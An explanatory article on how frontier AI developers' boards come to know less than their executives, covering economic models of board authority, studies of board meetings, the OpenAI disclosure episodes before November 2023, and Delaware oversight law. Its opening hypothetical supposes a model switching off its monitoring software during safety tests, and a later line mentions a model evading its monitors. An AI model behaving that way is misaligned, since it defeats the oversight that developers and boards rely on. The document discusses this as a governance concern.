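# Information asymmetry between frontier AI executives and the boards overseeing them

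## How a company's board comes to know less than its executives

A board of directors appoints a company's chief executive, oversees their work and can remove them, but does not run the company day to day. At a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available), the board is a small group of people, most of whom have other jobs. They have to judge research that changes from week to week, and they rely mostly on documents that the company's own executives write. The executives therefore know facts that the board needs but lacks, which economists call information asymmetry.

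In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

### What a board does, and for whom

Executives work for the company full time, hiring staff, spending money and setting research priorities. Directors meet periodically and approve large decisions, such as budgets, acquisitions and the choice of chief executive. They also advise management and monitor it, which sometimes means rejecting its proposals, and these two jobs can conflict. Some directors are executives themselves. An independent director is not an executive and has no material financial tie to the company or its management. Boards assign subjects such as the accounts or executive pay to committees, small groups of directors who study them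 in more depth and report back to the full board.

In an ordinary company, the directors oversee the executives on behalf of the shareholders. Some AI developers have other arrangements. A nonprofit parent is a charity or similar body that controls a business, and its directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose, not to investors. OpenAI's directors in 2023 sat on a board of this kind. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial return against that benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Under both arrangements, directors need a wider range of information. They can learn a fair amount about profit from the audited accounts, but almost nothing about whether a model is safe to release.

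### Three sources of the gap

Suppose a developer runs a new model through 200 safety tests, and in three of them the model switches off the software that monitors it. The directors could fail to learn this in three different ways.

Suppose a model fails three of 200 safety test runs. Executives might not tell the board, even if nobody decides to hide the result. It sits in a research team's files, no rule requires anyone to pass it up, and the next board meeting is six weeks away. (A former OpenAI director has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.) Or executives might correctly report a 98.5 percent pass rate on a slide but omit what happened in the three failures, which a director would most want to ask about. Or they might send all eighty pages of results to directors who cannot tell whether three failures in 200 are a minor anomaly or a reason to stop.

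If executives do not report something, the board can set out in writing what they must report and by when. If they report selectively, the board needs a source of facts that they do not edit, such as an internal audit unit or an outside organisation that tests the models. Directors who cannot interpret what they receive need technical knowledge, staff or time. A remedy for one of these problems does little for the others, and a board that mistakes one for another can easily make things worse, for instance by demanding fuller reports when its members already cannot understand the ones they get. Directors will find the three problems hard to tell apart, because in each case the board papers look complete and the vote goes through.

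### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model to explain why directors who can overrule a chief executive seldom do. The model distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and goes to whoever is informed. A board and its management are the first example the paper lists of the hierarchies it is meant to describe.

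The model has a superior (here the board) and a subordinate (the chief executive), who must choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. Both put in effort to learn what every project is worth. The chief executive succeeds with probability *e* and the board with probability *E*. Effort is burdensome for both, and each additional unit is more burdensome than the last. The project that is best for the board yields it a profit *B*. The chief executive's favourite yields the board only α*B* on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests align.

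Three things can then happen. If the board has learned the payoffs, it picks its own best project, whatever the chief executive proposes. If the board has learned nothing and the chief executive has, the board approves the proposal, because an average return of α*B* beats both guessing and doing nothing. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The board's expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of the board's own effort.

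As an illustration, suppose *B* is 100, α is 0.6, and the directors have time to master one decision in five, so that *E* is 0.2. The less often the board steps in, the harder the chief executive works to find good projects, and with a simple quadratic cost of effort this gives *e* = 1 − *E*, or 0.8. The board then makes its own choice in 20 percent of decisions and approves the chief executive's proposal in another 64 percent. In the remaining 16 percent, no project goes ahead. The expected profit is 58.4. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both sides favour the same project, so about a quarter of all decisions (0.4 × 64 percent) are approvals that an informed board would not have given. In each of those cases, approval is still the directors' best choice given what they know.

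If the directors find more time and come to understand half of all decisions, expected profit rises to 74, provided the chief executive investigates as much as before. But a chief executive who expects to be second-guessed has less reason to investigate, so *e* falls to 0.5 and expected profit reaches only 65. This loss of initiative is the part of the model that applies least well to an AI developer, whose executives have strong commercial reasons to understand their models however many questions directors ask.

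The conditions that move real authority to subordinates apply much better to boards. One is overload, because a superior with many matters to watch learns less about each. Another is urgency. Aghion and Tirole showed that the shorter a project's useful life, the less carefully the superior checks it and the more likely they are to simply approve it. They also remarked that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have no choice but to approve the annual report. Adding directors may not help, since people who share the benefit of checking may each leave the work to the others. If AI systems come to do much of the work of AI research and the research speeds up, overload and urgency both grow, because more decisions reach the board with less time for each. AI tools that help directors read faster would counter this, but only if someone other than the executives chooses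 what goes into them.

The model includes only one way for an uninformed board to exercise some real authority without mastering the whole decision, and it appears in a footnote. If the directors know that one of the options would do real damage but not which one, they can refuse to approve anything until the chief executive shows them evidence that rules out the damaging option. This works only if the directors can verify the evidence and know that there is a danger to ask about.

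The same model also covers whether a chief executive gains by sharing early information that would make the board's own inquiries easier. Sharing it raises the chance that the board will learn the payoffs and choose for itself. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate gains from this only if β, the share of the private benefit that the subordinate keeps when the superior chooses, is larger than *e*. With β at 0.6 and *e* at 0.8, as in the example, the chief executive does better to say nothing, but would have no reason to keep quiet if nobody could overrule the chief executive's choice.

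### Why stricter oversight can leave directors knowing less

Adams and Ferreira (2007) base their theory in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* on that last point. They start by observing that the same directors both advise and monitor. A chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice but also gives them the information they need to interfere. The algebra below follows the working-paper version of the same title (Adams and Ferreira, 2005).

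The company must choose a project, which the model represents as a point on a line. The owners' best point is unknown at first, and their loss is the square of the distance between it and the chosen point. The chief executive prefers a point a small distance *g* to one side of the owners' best point, and also gets a private benefit *b* from keeping control of the choice. Directors have expertise, but they can't use it unless they know which set of projects is relevant, and often only the chief executive knows that. The board's independence, *I*, runs from 0 to 1. More independent directors find it easier to oppose the chief executive, so they do it more.

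The chief executive then weighs the benefit of the board's advice against the risk of losing the decision. Without advice, the expected squared error in judging the best project is 1/12. Advice from an informed board reduces the error but does not eliminate it, because directors who disagree with the chief executive slant their advice to steer the choice. If *g* is 1/12, the error with advice is 1/36, so sharing information reduces it by 1/12 − 1/36, or about 0.056. But an informed board is more likely than an ignorant one to take the decision away. The probability rises by *I* × 1/36, and each time it happens the chief executive loses *b*, less a small gain from the better decision. If *b* is 4, the chief executive shares information only with a board whose independence is below about 0.50.

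| | Friendlier board (*I* = 0.4) | Stricter board (*I* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the chief executive from better advice | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Net cost to the chief executive of closer monitoring | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| Does the chief executive share? | Yes | No |
| Chance that the board imposes its own choice | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Owners' expected loss | 0.034 | 0.090 |

The comparison covers cases where the board can learn the relevant facts only from the chief executive. The percentages are tiny because of how the model scales the cost of monitoring, and only their order matters. The stricter board is twice as independent as the other, but it imposes its own choice less than half as often and leaves the owners with more than twice the loss.

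Adams and Ferreira assumed, with good reason, that the board cannot punish a chief executive for withholding information. Directors spend so little time in the company that they may not know what information to expect, and they cannot punish someone for withholding a document that may not exist. The assumption weakens once a company settles in advance which documents must exist. The model therefore applies when the chief executive decides what the board sees, not to every independent board.

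Splitting the jobs of advising and supervising between two boards, as German companies do with a management board and a supervisory board, doesn't help much either. In the model, the chief executive then talks freely to the advisers but still tells the supervisors nothing when *b* is large. Anything that lets directors learn the facts without the chief executive does help. Adams and Ferreira concluded that more independence cannot improve governance unless boards also get better access to information.

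Some evidence suggests that a board's two jobs, monitoring executives and advising them, compete. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, looked at companies where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main board committees. Those boards monitored better but gave weaker strategic advice. Their executives received less excess pay, and chief executives' departures were more closely linked to poor results.

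Founders who control AI companies probably put a high value on staying in control. In the model, the more a chief executive values control (the higher *b* is), the friendlier a board must be before the chief executive will confide in it. At *b* = 8, the threshold in the example drops from about 0.50 to 0.25. When the chief executive is usually the only one with the information, the owners in the model always do best to accept a board friendly enough to be told it. That advice depends on a small *g*, meaning that the chief executive and owners disagree only mildly. The model also leaves out catastrophic projects and harm to people outside the company. A board that must be able to stop a dangerous release cannot promise leniency in exchange for information.

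### When outside directors help

Testing any of this is hard because a company's performance affects which directors it chooses. A company in trouble may add independent directors, and a naive comparison would then make it look as if the directors had caused the trouble. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach treated this problem of cause and effect as the central difficulty of the field in their survey of research on boards.

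Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided much of this problem by studying a change in the law. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a run of corporate scandals, required every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, and stock exchange rules of 2003 required a majority of the board to be independent. Some companies already complied, but others had to bring in outsiders whether or not it suited them, so the change in their boards had little to do with how well the business was doing.

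The study then sorted companies by how hard it is for an outsider to become informed about them. In a July 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues described three measures of this, all based on stock analysts' forecasts of quarterly earnings: how many analysts follow the company, how wrong their forecasts are and how much they disagree. Few analysts, large errors and wide disagreement all suggest a company is hard to understand from outside. The sample covered 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. Over the last five of those years, the share with a majority of independent directors rose from about 76 to 94 percent.

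On average, the extra outsiders made no difference to performance, because two opposite effects offset each other. Where information was easy to acquire, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors was associated with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher; where it was hard to acquire, the return was 2.2 points lower. Tobin's Q, a ratio of a company's market value to its book value, was 11 percent higher in the first case and 17.8 percent lower in the second. These figures come from a rough draft and may differ in the published article, which reports the same pattern.

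The study's finding that independent directors help less when a company is harder for outsiders to understand probably applies to frontier developers, since an outsider needs a lot of time to understand what a frontier laboratory is doing. But the study's numbers don't carry over, so they can't establish that independent directors would harm these companies. The study's scale relies on analysts' earnings forecasts, which don't exist for a privately held developer. A founder-controlled company with listed shares has plenty of forecasts, but its business can be easy to value even when outsiders know little about its unreleased models. The study also measured success by profit and share value, which are only part of what the board of a public benefit corporation or a nonprofit parent has to protect. Its most useful lesson for such a board is that whether independence helps depends on how hard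 it is for directors to become informed, and the board can make that easier.

### What directors do in meetings

Unlike the evidence above, *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) shows what happens in board and committee meetings. It uses the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. A 2011 working paper by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describes the minutes, which cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, one year per company between 2007 and 2009, and record what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 items on which the directors received an update or made a decision.

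About two thirds of the issues were supervisory, such as audits, financial reports and contracts. In 99 percent of cases the directors had a single option to accept or reject. They disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, 2.5 percent of the time. They asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of the issues, which is roughly one request every two meetings at about six items a meeting. They took some initiative of their own on 8.1 percent. In 63 percent of meetings they did at least one of these three things. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach called such boards active monitors, which seems about right given that share of meetings, though generous given how seldom directors asked for more information.

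The 2.5 percent could reflect a board that approves what it cannot judge, or a chief executive who knows what the directors will refuse and never proposes it. Aghion and Tirole had foreseen this problem with measuring authority by counting refusals. The 8 percent is also ambiguous, because directors who ask for little may have what they need or may not know what is missing. The cases in the working paper are more helpful than these percentages. One company lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. Its chief executive kept the board up to date on the negotiations, then chose the new partner himself and announced the choice as an update. The directors voted only on the legal paperwork, two meetings later. At another company, the directors wanted deep budget cuts, but they passed the budget unchanged after the chief executive let them know that he would take such cuts as close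 to a vote of no confidence.

The companies Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied were state-controlled. Ministers chose the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and the law barred the chief executive from a seat on the board, although he attended nearly every meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argued that these boards resemble others in size and make-up, and that interviews with directors of large American companies give a similar picture. The general pattern of one proposal, few refusals and occasional questions is therefore a reasonable first guess for a privately held AI company, though the exact rates are not. Open disagreement is probably rarer still where a founder holds enough votes to replace the directors. The minutes also miss whatever passes between directors and the chief executive outside the meeting.

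One of the eleven companies had a young chief executive who was good at starting projects and bad at running the daily business. The board regularly received a set of operating indicators, but they got worse, and eventually he stopped reporting them. The directors took many months to agree that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found a position elsewhere, and the company's public statement thanked him for his contribution.

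## What OpenAI's board was not told before November 2023

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's board included three of the company's executives, Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). When former directors complain that nobody told "the board" about something, they mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have described the problem at length. Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined the board in 2021, and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in 2018. Both voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and left the board after he came back.

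Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charity's purpose. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. Jurors watched recordings of Toner's and McCauley's depositions (questioning under oath before a trial), and Altman testified in person. The jury's advisory verdict favored OpenAI, and the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle what Altman told the board, because Musk's claims were about the charity's purpose.

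The testimony deserves more weight than earlier interviews because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, but it still relies on people's memories of events several years old. Assertions that Musk's lawyers made in their questions are not evidence. Some of the most specific details come from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book about Altman, but her sources were not under oath.

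### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reported that Toner had said on a podcast that directors learned of the release on Twitter. She later repeated this under oath, testifying that she had seen screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. She was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

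McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified to the same and said the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that the launch happened without any communication with directors.

Zilis's evidence needs some care because she works for one of Musk's companies, is the mother of four of his children and was represented by his lawyers. Her answers in court also often differed slightly from those in her deposition. However, she was not obviously hostile to Altman in 2023, and she sent him a warm message after the board removed him. Reporters also disagree about when the directors complained. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) placed her remark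 in the period when OpenAI was preparing the launch, which would mean the directors knew it was coming. The longer quotation in The Verge's coverage, about "that whole massive thing happening", reads more like a complaint made afterwards.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, answered Toner and McCauley in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* describes them as arguing that it hardly mattered whether the directors knew about ChatGPT before its launch. They said OpenAI had released GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, eight months before the launch, and that ChatGPT was a research project whose commercial success nobody could have foreseen. In The Decoder's account, they did not claim that anyone had told the directors beforehand.

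There is good evidence that OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a major launch, and the software developer Simon Willison has collected several of the relevant statements. In his launch-day post, Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release", although he also predicted that language interfaces would be a big deal. Brockman later told Forbes that nobody on the team had been enamoured of it. The company had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised ones, and returned to it in November only after those failed to catch on internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, expected the chatbot to gain a following but to be far less popular than it became. Sandhini Agarwal, who also worked at OpenAI, said its uptake had surprised everyone there. Brockman, Schulman and Agarwal made these remarks in early 2023, before the directors' complaints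 became public, so they had no obvious reason to play down the launch to protect Altman.

Executives did not report the launch to the board, but they need not have intended to hide it. If they thought they were releasing a minor demo, they had no reason to put it on a board agenda. A rule requiring them to report important launches would probably have failed, because they did not expect this one to be important.

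### Would an ordinary board have expected notice?

Most corporate boards do not approve individual product releases, and few would expect advance notice of a free demo of an existing model. But they would expect to hear from the chief executive once the demo had a million users, which ChatGPT reached in five days. Altman wrote to the directors after the launch, but press reports of the testimony do not give the date.

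OpenAI's board, however, had the unusual job of overseeing the for-profit company beneath the charity, as McCauley told the court. That gave directors a reason to care about a public release even if they expected it to earn nothing. The age of GPT-3.5 is also a weaker reason for not telling them than it sounds. Software developers had been able to build on the model since March 2022, but ChatGPT made it available to anyone with a web browser, which increased the number of people who could misuse it or come to rely on it.

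Altman did tell the board about at least one planned release. On 1 October 2022, he emailed the directors that he wanted to create and release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and that they would discuss open-source strategy further at the next meeting. Willison (2026) published the passage after it came out in the lawsuit. The email makes the silence about ChatGPT harder to excuse, since a message of the same length would have been enough. The two releases differ somewhat, because OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off but could not have recalled a model that people had downloaded.

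Timing may do more than Altman's attitude to explain why the board was not told. The chatbot was probably still shelved when he sent that email. OpenAI revived it in November and launched it on the 30th, so the company could have made the whole decision between two board meetings. If AI speeds up research, more such decisions would fall between meetings.

An ordinary board would probably have wanted only a short note by launch day. OpenAI's outside directors had reason to expect earlier notice, but in the testimony that reporters described, no one mentions a rule requiring it.

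### The OpenAI Startup Fund

In 2021 OpenAI announced a venture fund under its own name. Directors were surprised to learn in 2023 that Altman personally owned the fund, then worth $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article summarising Hagey's reporting.

In the summer of 2023, a director overheard someone mention the fund at a dinner party, according to TBPN Digest (2025), another summary of Hagey's account. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* reports that the director learned the fund was allegedly not paying out to the investors who should have received the money. The board took months more to establish that Altman owned the fund.

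Toner's complaint, in her 2024 interview, was that Altman had not told the board about this while repeatedly presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. (No chief executive counts as an independent director, so her point was about the money.)

Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund and was its general partner only temporarily (Lopatto and Field, 2026). A general partner manages and legally controls a fund but does not necessarily share in its profits. He said he took the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced adverse tax consequences.

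This is a plausible reason for the arrangement, and in giving it Altman confirmed that he held the controlling position. But it doesn't explain why the directors had to find out for themselves. If the reason was tax, he could have explained it in one sentence of a board paper. If he held the role from 2021, he had held it for about two years when they found out.

The fund is mainly another case of executives not reporting something, but it also involved some selective reporting. Altman had no equity in OpenAI, but a director who heard only that would conclude that he had no financial tie to look into, and would have no reason to ask who owned a fund with OpenAI's name on it.

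An ordinary board would have expected to know about Altman's position at the fund. Companies and charities routinely ask directors and senior executives to list their outside interests every year, and a fund that carries the organisation's name belongs on that list even if its owner earns nothing from it. Taylor and Summers could argue that nobody foresaw ChatGPT's success, but disclosing Altman's position at the fund required no foresight.

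McCauley testified more generally that directors worried about Altman's failure to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers drew attention to OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman had a stake: Stripe (payments), Cerebras (chips) and Helion (fusion energy). These dealings are weaker evidence that the board lacked information. Zilis, for instance, testified that she had objected to a possible deal with Helion, in which Altman and Brockman had both invested, but her stated worry was that OpenAI would be betting heavily on an unproven technology. Altman said he recused himself from such deals and left them to the boards of the companies involved.

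### What directors heard about safety reviews

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, was supposed to review models before release. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had on multiple occasions given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, as South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reported. She said this had left the board with almost no way of knowing how well the processes worked.

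Hagey reports, for example, that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors the panel had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had approved only one.

If this is right, the directors received a wrong report, which is more dangerous than no report because they had no obvious reason to keep asking. Of the three sources of the gap, selective reporting fits best. The remedy is again for directors to see the panel's decisions directly rather than rely on an executive's account. Toner did that by asking for the paperwork, and this is the only episode here in which a director is known to have uncovered the problem by checking a claim.

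Altman may have made an honest mistake, such as taking an informal go-ahead for an approval or assuming that two pending reviews had finished. Reporters who covered his testimony did not describe an answer from him on this point. The example relies on Hagey's sources, and the panel's own papers would quickly confirm or refute it.

This episode shows more clearly than the others that even accurate reports can be hard for a board to interpret. In her deposition, Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. She said the panel's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director who knew exactly which enhancements the panel had approved would still have had to decide how far to rely on its approvals.

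### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the panel had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very capable AI, testified to this, according to TechCrunch.

The claim that executives kept the breach from the board comes from Hagey. According to TBPN Digest, Altman and Brockman did not mention it during a six-hour board meeting, and an independent director heard about it afterwards in a hallway conversation. Lack of time is a poor explanation for their silence in a meeting that long. But the published summaries don't establish when either of them learned of the breach, so they may not have known about it during the meeting.

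In OpenAI's defense, Microsoft ran the test, and Campbell herself said the model did not present a huge risk. She was concerned about precedent and wanted the company to have safety processes that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, though she called this her "speculative opinion". That comparison doesn't bear on what the directors knew, though it may have helped OpenAI with the jury.

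By Toner's account, OpenAI had only a few formal safety processes, and the test in India showed that Microsoft could bypass one of them. The test therefore deserved a mention to the board, even though an ordinary board would not expect to hear about every low-risk breach by a business partner. Knowing about it would have helped directors judge whether the process worked more than a list of approvals would have. If Hagey's account is correct, the executives did not report it.

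### GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, has the least public evidence. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo's questioning of an expert witness doesn't show that this happened, because he asked the witness to assume it, and the witness gave his opinion of how a board should respond if it were true (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

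Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said under oath that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She was probably describing the same episode. Her account supports the claim that Altman gave a colleague incorrect information, though he could have misunderstood the lawyers. It does not establish that the model was released without review.

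Murati is a useful witness because her loyalties are mixed. She testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive with her and set executives against each other. She has since co-founded a rival company, but in 2023 she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him.

The directors probably heard about this from other executives. That autumn, Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman to Toner. He later sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, as he confirmed in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

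In this case the false information reached an executive before it could reach the board. A director who doubted Altman might have quietly asked Murati whether the new model needed a review. If she had believed what Altman told her, she would have said no in good faith, and the director would have been reassured by what looked like a second source. Asking another executive is a good check only if that executive learned the facts some other way. Here, the lawyers or the panel could have answered directly.

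### Pattern or misunderstandings

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" for removing Altman and that the directors saw a pattern in his honesty and candour and in his resistance to oversight. McCauley said that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. She also accused him of lying to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley could check that claim without documents because it was about her own opinion.

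Altman rejected this account in general terms. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said he believed so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. DW reported that when Molo asked if he had misled people in business, Altman said "I do not think so". He also said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board.

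Toner complained in 2024 that Altman could always produce an innocuous explanation, and there is one for each of these episodes: ChatGPT was a small demo, the fund's ownership was a tax arrangement, and Microsoft ran the test in India. But the alleged omissions and errors all left directors either uninformed or with a more favorable impression than the facts supported. Honest confusion ought to have produced some mistakes in the other direction, such as telling the board that a model still needed an approval it already had.

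But nobody would remember a mistake like that, and nobody has counted the times when Altman did keep the directors informed, such as with the October 2022 email. The main accusers also worked together on the decision to remove him, so their accounts are not fully independent. The episodes are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's outside directors could not rely on Altman to tell them important news, and weaker evidence that he set out to deceive them.

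| Episode | How directors found out | Type of failure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, November 2022 | Screenshots on Twitter, by Toner's account | Executives did not report it | Three former directors testified that the board had no notice. Statements from the time support OpenAI's claim that insiders expected little. |
| Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund | A remark at a dinner party, then months of inquiry | Executives did not report it; Altman's statements about his finances were selective | Altman confirmed under oath that he was general partner. The claim that he did not tell the board rests on Toner's recollection in an interview and on Hagey's sources. |
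| Approval of three GPT-4 enhancements | Toner asked for the documentation | Inaccurate report, closest to selective reporting | Hagey's sources, along with Toner's more general recollection in an interview |
| GPT-4 test in India | A hallway conversation after a board meeting | Executives did not report it | Campbell testified to the test. The silence at the meeting rests on Hagey's sources. |
| Safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Probably from other executives in autumn 2023 | Inaccurate information reached an executive on whom the board might have relied | Murati testified that Altman misinformed her about a review. The release without a review is a contention by Musk's lawyer. |

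## Deciding what must be reported to the board

Nobody has testified that OpenAI's executives broke a rule when they left ChatGPT off the board's agenda in 2022. A board that wants to hear about such things has to write the rule itself, because company law requires much less than one might expect. The law is still the place to start, since judges have described boards without reporting rules in some detail.

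### The duty to have a reporting system

Many American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed most of the law on directors' duties. The duty of oversight dates from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and the affair cost it about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice.

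Chancellor William Allen explained directors' duties while deciding whether to approve a settlement in a case where he thought the directors had very probably done nothing wrong. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that brings managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion need not operate a "corporate system of espionage", but Allen refused to read this as permission to go without a reporting system until something looked wrong. He left the level of detail to the directors' judgment and accepted that a sensible system would sometimes miss things.

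The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) concerned Blue Bell, which makes almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and it recalled all its products. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on safety reports. In January 2014 a laboratory twice reported probable listeria at one plant. The board met five days after the second report, and the minutes include no discussion of it. Managers received ten positive tests that year, but they told the directors about a good report from a state regulator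 and an outside sanitation audit that "went well".

This selective reporting would have been hard for the board to spot. The directors argued that Blue Bell followed food regulations, had safety manuals and regularly briefed them on operations. The court was not persuaded, because inspectors gave their findings to managers, not to the board, and managers mention operations at almost any board meeting. The board needed its own system for hearing about food safety, which the court called "mission critical".

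*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) followed two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed everyone on board. Boeing's board had five standing committees, and its audit committee regularly heard about risk and compliance, but no committee was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. Shareholders alleged that the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of its development until regulators grounded it. A former director had said that the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

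Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim proceed against the directors for both failing to set up a system and ignoring a warning. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

Both rulings came at a stage when judges have to assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, so neither established what happened. But the Boeing case is a useful warning for AI developers. An AI developer's audit committee could easily receive a thorough risk report every quarter that covers lawsuits, data protection and chip supply but not whether the newest model evades its monitors.

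### Officers have a duty to report upward

*Caremark* put the duty on directors, who depend on executives to carry it out. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) extended the duty to corporate officers, the senior executives who run parts of the company. Shareholders alleged that McDonald's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had committed some of it himself.

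Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers must make a good faith effort to set up the systems that supply directors with information. They must also deal with serious warning signs in their own area or report them upward, and they cannot ignore credible evidence of lawbreaking just because it arises outside that area. At an AI developer, an officer in charge of safety who learned that a team had illegally concealed test results could not keep it to themselves. Researchers who are not officers have no such duty, though at a frontier developer they will often be the first to know about a problem.

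The ruling also drew on an older principle that agents must disclose facts they should know might affect their principals' decisions. This principle is close to the selection rule below.

### Why directors are rarely liable

Allen called the claim that directors failed to monitor a company "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The plaintiff has to show that the directors acted in bad faith by consciously failing to do their job, not just that they were careless. Officers get the same protection. The McDonald's suit shows how strong that protection is. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that Laster dismissed the case, including the claims against the directors, on 1 March 2023, five weeks after ruling that officers have a duty of oversight.

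Strine's opinion lists earlier cases that failed even though the companies had done serious harm or lost a great deal of money. In one, General Motors customers had been killed and injured, and in another, Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. These companies had some kind of reporting system, and a shareholder who says only that it should have been better will lose. In another of the cases, *Desimone v. Barrows*, managers had deliberately kept information from the audit committee. The directors were not liable for that, which is fair to them, but it means the oversight duty does little to help a board whose executives deceive it.

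Some oversight claims against directors survive. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, described the Boeing ruling as one of a series in which directors faced possible personal liability after a product-safety disaster. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* reported that the Delaware Supreme Court had revived shareholders' oversight claims against directors and officers of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen over its role in the opioid crisis. But these rulings came after the harm, and most depended on whether the board had tried to oversee the company at all.

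OpenAI's board in 2023 might well have passed this test, since it had a joint panel with Microsoft for reviewing models and its directors asked questions about safety. The duty also fits AI risk loosely, because the cases mostly concern companies that broke the law, and a developer can release a dangerous model legally. And because a charity has no shareholders, usually only a state attorney general can sue its directors.

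### What a director may ask to see

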